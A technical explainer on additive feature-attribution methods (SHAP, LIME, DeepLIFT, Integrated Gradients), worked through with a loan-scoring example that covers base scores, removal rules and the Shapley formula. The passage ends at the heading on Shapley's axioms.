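# Additive explanations of a model's output: base score, feature contributions, and their link to LIME and Shapley values

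## What does it mean to explain a score as a base value plus contributions?

An additive explanation splits one output of a machine-learning model into a constant plus one number for each part of the input. Together, these add up to the output, exactly or approximately. People use such explanations for models that are too large or complex to read directly, such as a neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees. The two dominant methods of choosing the numbers are LIME and SHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) describes SHAP as the most commonly used interpretation method in practice.

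The explanation breaks up a score, the single number that a model returns for a single input, such as a credit score or the probability that a patient has the flu. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, uses flu as its opening example. The model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards that prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. If a classifier returns one number per class, each class gets its own explanation.

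A feature here is a unit of the input that one can keep or remove, such as a table column, a word, an image patch or a document. It can differ from what the model takes in. A text classifier may work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, while the explanation uses the words themselves. An image network takes in three colour values per pixel, while the explanation usually uses "super-pixels", which are connected patches of similar pixels. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so keeping or removing patches cannot reveal the reason for the label.

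### The table of scores

Take an invented example. A lender's model gives a loan applicant 67 points, on the strength of three features: income (1), repayment history (2) and job tenure (3). To find out what each feature did for the score, one can ask what the model would have given had it known only some of them. A set of features that one keeps while removing the others is a coalition, written S. The rule that assigns a score to every coalition is the value function, written v(S). With three features there are eight coalitions:

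| Features kept | Coalition S | Score v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 40 |
| income | 1 | 46 |
| repayment history | 2 | 43 |
| job tenure | 3 | 40 |
| income, repayment history | 12 | 53 |
| income, job tenure | 13 | 46 |
| repayment history, job tenure | 23 | 45 |
| all three | 123 | 67 |

The top row holds the empty score, 40, and the bottom row holds the full score, 67, which is the model's actual output for this applicant. The gap is the difference between them, 27 points. Only the bottom row comes straight from the model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that most models need all of their inputs to produce an output, so filling in the other rows requires first choosing what to put in place of a missing income or job tenure. Several methods are in use, and they lead to different tables. For now, we take the eight scores as given.

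Every coalition is scored, rather than each feature being removed once and the drop noted, because a feature's effect depends on which others are present. Job tenure on its own adds nothing to the empty score (40 to 40), yet removing it from the complete application lowers the score by 14 points (67 to 53). Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of "1 OR 1". Someone who knows logic will still answer 1 if either value is hidden, so removing one value at a time would lead to the absurd conclusion that neither had anything to do with the result.

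The table has 2^M rows for M features, because each feature is either in or out of a coalition. That makes 8 rows for the loan and 1,048,576 for an input with twenty features, which is too many to read. Covert and colleagues therefore see a need for some technique that condenses the table into a summary. Additive explanations are one such technique. Others select a small subset of features that keeps the score high by itself, without giving any numbers.

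### The additive surrogate

To write the summary down, give each feature a presence indicator z_i, equal to 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is removed. A row of the table then corresponds to a string of zeros and ones: income and job tenure without repayment history is z = (1, 0, 1). The additive surrogate is the function

g(z) = φ0 + φ1 z1 + φ2 z2 + … + φM zM,

or, more compactly, g(z) = φ0 + Σ φ_i z_i. The constant φ0 is the base score and the weight φ_i is the contribution of feature i. This is the definition that Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they call g an "explanation model". Their thought was that a simple model is its own best explanation, and that for a complex model one has to find a simpler stand-in.

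For the loan, one such surrogate has the base score 40 and the contributions 12 for income, 10 for repayment history and 5 for job tenure. Later sections derive these numbers; reading them takes only addition:

40 + 12 + 10 + 5 = 67.

The applicant's score starts at a base value of 40 points, which is the score when nothing is known about the applicant. Income adds 12 points, repayment history adds 10 and job tenure adds 5, for a final score of 67. All three contributions are positive here, but a feature that lowers the score has a negative contribution.

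The surrogate g describes only one applicant, because the table it stands in for is that applicant's. Although g looks like an ordinary linear model, z1 has only two values, "this applicant's income is present" and "this applicant's income is absent", so g can't be used to predict what would happen if the income doubled. An applicant with a different income has a different table and so a different surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues call the aim of matching the model around one input local fidelity. They warn that it does not imply fidelity to the model as a whole, because features that matter a great deal across all inputs may not matter for a particular one, and vice versa.

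The surrogate usually only approximates even its own table. It has M + 1 numbers with which to match 2^M scores. For the loan, that means four numbers and eight scores, and no four numbers match them all. Matching the empty score requires φ0 = 40, and matching the three rows with a single feature then requires φ1 = 6, φ2 = 3 and φ3 = 0. These values add up to 49 points for the full application, but the model gives it 67. The missing 18 points come from interaction, meaning effects that arise only when features are present together, and a sum of separate terms cannot represent them. An exact fit is possible only if each feature adds the same amount to every coalition it joins, but income adds 6 points to the empty coalition and 22 to the coalition of the other two features.

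So the surrogate with contributions of 12, 10 and 5 must be wrong somewhere. It matches the table in the top and bottom rows but is 5 to 11 points too high in all six rows between them. For income and job tenure together, it gives 57, while the table has 46. Whether this error is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. *Beyond Additivity* (2025), which aims to relax the additive form, still attributes the appeal of these explanations to that form, because a person can take in a short list of separate effects, while the model's real dependence on its inputs is seldom that simple.

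### Completeness, and two constants that are easy to confuse

The surrogate above has a property that many methods aim for and some guarantee. Its contributions add up exactly to the gap:

φ1 + φ2 + … + φM = v(all features) − v(no features).

For the loan, the contributions add up to the score minus the base value: 12 + 10 + 5 = 67 − 40. This report calls this property completeness, following Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It has other names, mostly because researchers arrived at it from different directions. Game theorists call it efficiency, as do Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call it summation-to-delta, where delta is the difference between the output and a reference output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise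 Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use a closely related property for neural networks called conservation: the total must stay the same as the output is passed back from layer to layer, so that the pixels' shares add up to the whole output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), who compare these conditions in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find that they are the closest thing the field has to a universal target.

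Lundberg and Lee's term, local accuracy, means that the surrogate reproduces the model's output when every feature is present, that is, φ0 + Σ φ_i = v(all features). This is equivalent to completeness if and only if the base score equals the empty score. The base score is a constant in the surrogate, while the empty score is an entry in the table. The definition of g does not make them equal, so a method has to enforce this.

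Ordinary least squares fits the surrogate to the loan table by choosing the four numbers that minimize the sum of squared errors over the eight rows. This gives a base score of 35.5 and contributions of 11, 9 and 4. In the six middle rows, this surrogate is off by at most 4.5 points, which is much better than the surrogate with contributions of 12, 10 and 5. But its base score is 4.5 points below the empty score, its contributions sum to 24 although the gap is 27, and it gives the complete application 59.5 points. LIME uses this general kind of fit. Covert and colleagues write it with a free constant, while the formula in the original LIME paper has no constant. KernelSHAP, the regression method that Lundberg and Lee built for SHAP, requires the surrogate to match the table's scores for the empty and complete applications, so its base score is the empty score.

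The model's intercept and the base score are easy to confuse, and Lundberg and Lee seem to have done so. For a linear model f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b with independent features, they give the contributions as w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), where E[x_i] is the feature's average value, and the base score as b. The contributions are correct, since they sum to the difference between this output and the model's average output. But adding b to them gives f(x) only if the average terms, Σ w_i E[x_i], sum to zero. The base score should be the average output, b + Σ w_i E[x_i], which is the empty score when "knowing nothing" means averaging over the data.

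SHAP usually starts from that average. A contribution of 12 for income means that income adds 12 points relative to the score for an application whose feature values are all unknown. The 40 in the total of 67 is that starting score, not a part that the features failed to explain.

Completeness alone allows many different splits. Contributions of 9, 9 and 9 also sum to 27, and so do 27, 0 and 0. Bach and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own work. They constructed a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel could count as evidence against the model's answer. Choosing one split therefore requires something beyond completeness, and SHAP uses a set of further conditions borrowed from game theory.

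### Where the idea comes from

Additive explanations are older than LIME. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its players, to compare the importance of predictors in a regression. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the same rule to single predictions in 2010. Their paper opens with an example from a simpler model, whose contributions can be read off directly. For one Titanic passenger, the prior chance of survival is 32% and the model predicts 67%. In the explanation, being female accounts for the rise, while third class and adulthood both count against survival.

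LIME followed in 2016 and reached a similar form without game theory. It approximates a complicated model near a given input with a simple one, a linear function of features marked as present or absent. In November of that year, Lundberg and Lee published a short paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which extended Štrumbelj's method to cover a range of newer ones. The full version in 2017 defined the class of "additive feature attribution methods", whose explanations have the form g(z) = φ0 + Σ φ_i z_i, and placed six existing methods in it.

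Besides LIME, the six methods include two that are specific to neural networks. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs. The other is layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach and colleagues. The remaining three methods compute or estimate Shapley values: Shapley regression values, from Lipovetsky and Conklin; Shapley sampling values, from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's later work; and Quantitative Input Influence. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) introduced the last of these in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, motivated partly by credit and insurance decisions. The six methods differ in what they do to a feature when z_i = 0.

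| Method | What "removed" means |
| --- | --- |
| LIME | a word's count becomes zero; an image patch turns grey, or takes the average colour of its neighbours |
| DeepLIFT | the input takes a reference value that the user chooses |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | the input takes the value zero |
| Shapley regression values | a model trained without the feature makes the prediction |
| Shapley sampling values | values from the training data replace the feature's own, and the method averages the resulting scores |
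| Quantitative Input Influence | the feature takes random values from its own distribution, independently of the other features |

Some of these methods fit the class more loosely than the table suggests. Covert and colleagues classify Lipovetsky and Conklin's method as one that explains a model's error over a whole dataset, so the version that compares predictions on a single input is Lundberg and Lee's interpretation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation don't score coalitions. They work backwards through the network once and return a number for each input feature, and we can then write the surrogate from those numbers. Any constant and any M numbers define a function of the form g, so an explanation can belong to the class without being accurate.

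## What score does the model give when a feature is absent?

Seven of the eight scores in the loan table depend on what the model receives in place of a removed feature, and the contributions depend on those scores.

### Four ways to fill in the table

There are four common rules for scoring an input with features removed. Here f is the model, x is the input to explain, x_S is the part of x made up of the features that are kept, and −S marks the removed features. E is an average, and X is a row drawn at random from the data. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) sets out the first three rules side by side. The fourth, retraining, is an older alternative.

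| Rule | Score v(S) | Empty score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reference input r | f(x_S, r_−S) | f(r) |
| Marginal average | E[f(x_S, X_−S)] | E[f(X)] |
| Conditional average | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | E[f(X)] |
| Retraining | f_S(x_S), where f_S is a model trained on the features in S only | the constant that a model without inputs returns |

The row for income alone has the score 46. With a fixed reference input, 46 is the model's score for an invented applicant with this applicant's income and a reference applicant's repayment history and job tenure. If no features are kept, the model scores the reference applicant.

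The marginal average repeats this with many reference applicants, usually a sample of the training data called the background data. It combines this applicant's income with each background applicant's history and tenure, runs the model on each combination and averages the scores. Many papers call this rule "interventional" because it fixes the income without regard to the history and tenure that normally go with it. KernelSHAP takes all the removed values from the same background row, so they stay consistent with one another, while Quantitative Input Influence draws each one separately.

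The conditional average, also called "observational", is the model's mean score among people who have this applicant's income. It is the expected score for a person when only their income is known. If high earners tend to repay on time, the people averaged for a high-income applicant will also tend to have good repayment histories.

Retraining produces a different model from the lender's, so the 46 would come from a model trained without history or tenure. A model without any inputs can only return a constant, and if training minimizes squared error, that constant is the average outcome in the training data.

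Every rule for handling absent features gives the score f(x) when all features are present, so Shapley contributions always add up to f(x) minus the empty score, which is the score when all features are absent. The rules can differ in the size of this difference and in how they divide it among the features.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then made two assumptions to simplify the computation. The first, that the features are independent, reduces the conditional average to the marginal average. The second, that the model is also linear, reduces it further to a single run on the average input. This last step can be badly wrong for nonlinear models. For example, if f = x1² and x1 is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the score of the average input is 0 but the average score is 1. KernelSHAP makes only the first simplification and uses the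 marginal average. As Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, it therefore estimates a different quantity from the one in SHAP's definition. The two can be far apart when features are correlated.

### Credit for a feature that the model never uses

Suppose the model is f = x1 and ignores a second feature, x2. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. The input to explain is (2, 2), so the score is 2.

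| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The rules give different results in one row, where only x2 is kept. The marginal rule averages x1 over all the data and gets 0. The conditional rule averages x1 over the cases where x2 = 2. For standard normal variables with correlation ρ, that average is ρ·x2, here 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

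With two features, the Shapley value of a feature is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Under the marginal rule, x1 adds 2 either way and x2 adds nothing, so the contributions are 2 and 0. Under the conditional rule:

φ1 = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2

φ2 = ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8

Both pairs sum to 2, so we can't use completeness to decide which is right. The credit for x2 comes entirely from the correlation. At ρ = 0 the two rules give the same credit, and at ρ = 1 the conditional rule splits the credit evenly.

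Retraining can give the same answer as the conditional rule. If the outcome in the training data is x1 plus noise, a linear model trained only on x2 predicts 0.8·x2, which is again 1.6 for this input.

This does not violate the Shapley value's guarantee that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the guarantee applies to the table v, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains. In the conditional column, x2 raises the empty score from 0 to 1.6. People who want the guarantee to hold for the model f have to choose a v that provides it.

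### Faithful to the model or faithful to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that x2 should not get its 0.8. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number entered into the model. Real incomes and repayment histories may influence each other in ways that nobody fully knows, but inside the computer the inputs simply cause the output. To measure the effect of some inputs, one sets them to given values and lets the others vary as they normally do. Causal inference writes the resulting average output as E[Y given do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" marks a value that is set rather than observed. For a model's inputs, this equals the marginal average. The conditional average also includes what can be inferred about the removed features from the kept ones. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that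 SHAP's software was right to use the marginal average and that its definition was wrong to use the conditional one, and they warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who computes conditional contributions may wrongly conclude that a lender's model uses a sensitive feature. The feature can receive a large contribution even if the lender deliberately kept it out of the model. They also fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to records of 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule gave nonzero contributions to the other seven, while a fixed reference input gave them zero.

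Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested the two rules on loans. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and reset up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the marginal contribution of a feature in a linear model is w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), where w_j is its weight, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is reset to its average. The marginal contribution is still the right quantity for an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form moved the score.

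One argument for the conditional rule is that the marginal rule can run the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example above, people with x1 = 2 have an average x2 of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Yet about one time in six, the marginal rule pairs x1 = 2 with an x2 of −1 or lower, more than four standard deviations below that average. This does no harm when f = x1, but a flexible model may return almost anything for such an input because its training data contained nothing similar.

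Some of these inputs are impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature, x3, is the product of the first two, x1 and x2. If x3 is taken from another row while x1 and x2 are kept, it no longer equals their product. The model's output for such combinations "holds little practical relevance", according to *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues more generally that fixed-reference and marginal methods give too much weight to the algebraic form of the model and too little to the statistical structure of the data.

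Sometimes the goal is to learn about the process that produced the data rather than about the model. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and so tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. When they ranked genes by average size of contribution, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true causes than the marginal one at each position in the list. A gene that the lasso dropped may still be a cause, and the conditional rule can give it a contribution through its correlated neighbours. The choice of model was part of the problem, since with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, the marginal contributions were spread among them too.

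Whether credit for unused features is an advantage or a defect depends on the question. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people and left out body mass index. The conditional rule still gave the index credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such credit as a false alarm, but Chen and colleagues suggest it might help catch a model that relies on an excluded sensitive feature through proxies. I think both descriptions are accurate, because knowing a patient's body mass index helps predict this model's output, but changing the index in the patient's record would not change the output.

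The contributions have a fixed total, so giving credit to an unused feature takes it from the others. If an explanation of f = x1 lists only x1, the contribution of x1 is 2. Adding the unused x2 to the list lowers it to 1.2. Kumar and colleagues show the same effect when a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature. Two models with identical outputs on all real data get different conditional explanations, depending on whether the copy counts as a feature. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the rules a catch-22.

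One compromise, described in *RelShap* (2026), is to respect a dependency only in the direction in which one feature determines another. If x2 is computed from x1, keeping x1 also fixes x2, but keeping x2 leaves x1 at its overall average. In a linear model with two features, this gives x1 half of x2's marginal contribution.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the use, and that most uses of explainable AI call for the marginal rule because they aim to explain the model itself. That seems right for the loan applicant, but if the features are strongly correlated and the model is flexible, marginal contributions partly reflect how the model behaves on loan applications that nobody would submit.

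### Estimating the conditional average

The marginal rule needs only some background rows and access to the model. The conditional rule needs a separate average for every coalition except the empty and full ones, and each average depends on a distribution that must be estimated.

One method is to average the model's scores over the rows of the data that match the kept values exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when each of an applicant's values occurs only once in the data. The only matching row is then the applicant's own, so every coalition with at least one feature gets the full score, and all features receive equal contributions regardless of the model. In the correlated example, the contributions would be 1 and 1 instead of 1.2 and 0.8. Accepting near matches helps, but the contributions then depend on how close a match must be.

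In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared ways to estimate the model's average score given the kept features. Some methods generate plausible values for the removed features and average the model's scores over them. Others use regression, training a second model to predict the first model's score from the kept features. This works because the conditional average is the prediction with the least expected squared error. The main simulations used eight normally distributed features with four levels of correlation, which made it possible to compute the true conditional contributions and measure each method's error.

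| Approach | How it works | What the simulations found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | draws removed values from random training rows, as the marginal rule does | accurate with little or no dependence, often the worst with strong dependence |
| Parametric | assumes a known family of distributions, such as the normal | the most accurate in most settings if the assumption is about right |
| Generative | trains a flexible model to produce the removed values | usually second best with low to moderate dependence |
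| Separate regressions | trains one regression per coalition | improves as dependence grows, and often does better if the regression resembles the model |
| Single regression | trains one regression for all coalitions | usually less accurate than separate regressions |

The advantage of the parametric methods depends on the data following the distribution they assume. When Olsen and colleagues replaced the normal data with skewed, heavy-tailed data, the method that assumed normality did worse.

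On real data, the true contributions are unknown, so they measured how far the estimated coalition scores lay from the model's actual outputs. Lower is better, but the lowest possible value is unknown. For a dataset on abalone, a shellfish, in which all continuous features had pairwise correlations above 0.775, the independence method scored 8.67 and the best methods 1.17. For census data with almost uncorrelated continuous features, the scores were much closer, at 0.041 and 0.026. On the census data, the independence method took a little over an hour of processor time, while the most accurate method took more than 35 days.

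The study uses the conditional average as its standard of comparison. It shows that the marginal rule approximates this average poorly when features are strongly dependent, but it does not settle which of the two a user should choose.

Estimation has since become faster. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) used TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN makes predictions for a new table without further training, which avoids most of the computation involved in running one regression per coalition. It was the most accurate method in most cases, and in the others it came close to the best method in a fraction of the running time. On simulated normal data, methods that assumed normality still did better.

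Recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for tree-based models, apply the marginal rule by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). A SHAP chart with no stated rule therefore probably uses the marginal one.

### The base score of a linear model

The linear model f = 3·x1 + 2·x2 + 10 shows what the base score depends on. For the input (7, 5), the score is 21 + 10 + 10 = 41. Under the fixed-reference rule, a feature's contribution in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference value. The marginal rule gives the same formula, with the feature's background average as the reference value.

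| Comparison values for (x1, x2) | Base score | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 41 |
| (4, 2), the average of all the data | 26 | 9 | 6 | 41 |
| (6, 4), the average of a high-scoring subgroup | 36 | 3 | 2 | 41 |

All three rows use the same model and input. If x1 averaged 8 in the background data, its contribution would be −3. The conditional rule, applied to all the data, has the same base score as the marginal rule, 26, but divides the remaining 15 points differently if the features are correlated.

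The table also shows the effect of the error in Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models (Corollary 1), which sets φ0 = b. This combines the base score from the first row, 10, with the contributions from the second, 9 and 6, giving 25 instead of 41. Using the average output, 10 + 12 + 4 = 26, as the base score gives the correct sum, 26 + 9 + 6 = 41.

### Choosing the reference input and the background data

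When features interact, changing the reference input can change how they share credit for the score, as well as their distances from the reference values. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x1·x2 with the input (1, 1), whose score is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, changing either feature alone leaves the score at 0, so each gets a contribution of ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, x1 already has its input value, so x2 gets the full contribution of 1.

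A neutral reference may not exist, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). In an image, zero means black, so a pixel that is already black gets a contribution of zero, however much its darkness matters to the model. The average of a large photo collection is a uniform grey, which hardly resembles a photograph. In a table, the coding of a column can also matter. If a linear model codes gender as 0 and 1 and the reference is 0, people coded 0 always get a contribution of zero for gender, and swapping the codes gives that zero to the other group instead. With the average as the reference, the coding makes no difference.

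Averaging over background data avoids dependence on a single reference, but the explanation still depends on which rows are used, partly because of sampling error. For example, if f = x1 and x1 is standard normal, the average over 100 random background rows typically differs from the true mean by about 0.1. The base score is off by that amount, and the contribution of x1 is off by the same amount in the opposite direction.

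*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement alternative made from slag, tested KernelSHAP with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows. The average size of each feature's contribution over the test set barely changed between 150 and 200. Individual explanations can still vary when these averages are stable. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated explanations of the same predictions and found that several of the features whose contributions shifted most had small contributions on average, so modest fluctuations could change their rank. Using more background rows reduces this kind of noise, but the analyst still has to choose whether to compare a loan applicant with all applicants or only with those the lender approved.

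## Why do Shapley contributions add up to the whole gap, and are they the only ones that do?

Once a value function has filled in the loan table, the scores of the empty and complete applications differ by 27 points, and an additive explanation has to divide those points among income, repayment history and job tenure. Neither of the two obvious ways to measure what each feature is worth gives numbers that sum to 27.

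| Rule | Income | Repayment history | Job tenure | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the feature from the complete application | 67 − 45 = 22 | 67 − 46 = 21 | 67 − 53 = 14 | 57 |
| Add the feature alone to the empty application | 46 − 40 = 6 | 43 − 40 = 3 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 9 |

Removal overcounts because some points depend on several features at once. Taking away income loses those points, and taking away repayment history instead loses the same points, so they are counted twice. Addition undercounts because those points never appear when only one feature is present. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group that earns 1 if everybody takes part and 0 otherwise. The group loses the whole 1 if any member leaves, so it can't pay each member the amount it would lose without them.

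The errors can also go in the opposite direction. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) uses a game whose three players earn 7, 11 and 14 alone but only 25 together. Adding up what each player earns alone gives 32, which is too much. Adding up how much the total falls when each player is removed gives 2 + 4 + 7 = 13, which is too little, because the players partly duplicate one another's work.

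Rescaling the removal numbers can make them add up to the gap in some cases, but not in all. For the loan, multiplying them by 27/57 gives about 10.4, 9.9 and 6.6, which sum to 27 up to rounding. For "1 OR 1", removing either input changes nothing, so both removal numbers are zero and still sum to zero after any rescaling, while the gap is not zero.

### Adding features one after another

A better method is to add the features in sequence and credit each one with the change in score when it joins those already present. This change is the feature's marginal contribution to that coalition. In the order income, history, tenure, the score goes from 40 to 46 to 53 to 67, so the features get 6, 7 and 14 points. In the reverse order it goes from 40 to 40 to 45 to 67, so tenure gets 0, history 5 and income 22. Both sets of numbers sum to 27, because the intermediate scores cancel:

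(46 − 40) + (53 − 46) + (67 − 53) = 67 − 40 = 27.

The same cancellation works for any table and any number of features. Suppose S_k is the coalition of the first k features to enter, so S_0 is empty and S_M contains all M features. Then the steps v(S_k) − v(S_k−1) sum to v(S_M) − v(S_0), which is the gap.

| Order of entry | Income | Repayment history | Job tenure | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
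| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 27 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 21 | 0 | 27 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 27 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 21 | 0 | 27 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 22 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Average | 12 | 10 | 5 | 27 |

So completeness holds for every order and gives no reason to prefer one. The order matters a great deal for job tenure, which gets 14 points whenever it enters last and nothing in three of the other four orders. Someone who wanted to show that tenure hardly mattered could pick an order in which it gets nothing, and the contributions would still add up to the whole gap.

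The last row is the Shapley value, which weights all orders equally. Any other weighting would also be complete, since an average of splits that each sum to 27 also sums to 27. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, show that these weighted averages are exactly the rules that are complete, linear (a condition explained below), and "reasonable", meaning that no feature gets less than its smallest marginal contribution or more than its largest. They state this last condition for tables in which adding a feature never lowers the score, as is true of the loan. The game theorist Robert Weber had reached a close result earlier. With three features there are six orders and infinitely many ways to weight them.

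### The Shapley formula

Listing orders quickly becomes impractical, because ten features have 3,628,800 of them. Many orders give a feature the same marginal contribution, however, since only the set of features that came before it matters and not their sequence. Grouping the orders by that set gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with feature i added. The fraction is the share of the M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange those members and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the features that come after. With three features, the weight is ⅓ for the empty coalition, ⅙ for each coalition of one other feature and ⅓ for the coalition of both others. For income:

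φ1 = ⅓(46 − 40) + ⅙(53 − 43) + ⅙(46 − 40) + ⅓(67 − 45) = 2 + 1⅔ + 1 + 7⅓ = 12.

These unequal weights make the contributions add up to the whole gap. Giving each of the four coalitions a weight of ¼ instead produces the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. For the loan, the Banzhaf values are 11, 9 and 4, which sum to 24.

Completeness can also be proved directly from the formula by adding up the weights that each score receives across all the contributions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives the full proof. For example, the score for income and history together, v(12) = 53, has weight ⅙ in the contributions of both income and history, because each can complete the pair, and weight −⅓ in the contribution of tenure, because tenure can join the pair. The total is ⅙ + ⅙ − ⅓ = 0.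 In general, the score of a coalition S that is neither empty nor full enters |S| contributions with a plus sign and M − |S| contributions with a minus sign. The weights in each group add up to |S|!(M − |S|)!/M! before the signs are applied, so the two groups cancel. Only the full score, with total weight 1, and the empty score, with total weight −1, remain.

This also means that checking the sum won't reveal errors in the middle of the table. Suppose a bug in the code that fills in missing values changed v(12) from 53 to 65. The contributions would change from 12, 10 and 5 to 14, 12 and 1, but would still sum to 27.

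### Completeness in DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

Methods for neural networks can satisfy completeness without scoring any coalitions. Suppose a network has a single unit, f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2), and we compare the input (6, 2) with the reference input (0, 0). The outputs are 6 and 0, so the gap is 6.

DeepLIFT divides the change at each unit of the network among that unit's inputs. Before the cut-off at zero, the unit's value rises by 8, from −2 to 6, with x1 contributing 6 and x2 contributing 2. After the cut-off, the output rises by only 6, from 0 to 6, so DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule multiplies both shares by 6/8, which gives 4.5 and 1.5. In a deeper network, the method repeats this from the output back to the network's inputs. The shares at every unit sum to that unit's change, so the shares of the network's inputs sum to the change in the output, which is called the summation-to-delta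 property. In Lundberg and Lee's additive form, the base score is f(r), the output for the reference input r.

Integrated Gradients is the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in the paper that introduced the term completeness. It moves all the features together from their reference values to their actual values in a straight line, and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

φ_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

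The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes with feature i at that point on the line. In the example, the unit's value before the cut-off is 8α − 2, so the output stays at zero for the first quarter of the path, and both derivatives are 1 after that. The contributions are therefore 6 × ¾ = 4.5 and 2 × ¾ = 1.5, the same as DeepLIFT's. Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps between reference and input become small. They also identify Integrated Gradients with the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists use to share costs.

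Completeness follows from the chain rule. The output changes along the path at the rate Σ (x_i − r_i) ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change, f(x) − f(r), and the integral of each term is that feature's contribution. This is the continuous version of the cancelling scores. Adding features one at a time also leads from the reference to the input, but in jumps along one axis after another.

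Different sets of contributions can add up to the same total. With the same reference input, the Shapley values in the example are 5 and 1, because x1 adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, while x2 adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also explain the whole gap of 6, but they assign 1.5 to x2 instead of 1.

### Shapley's axioms

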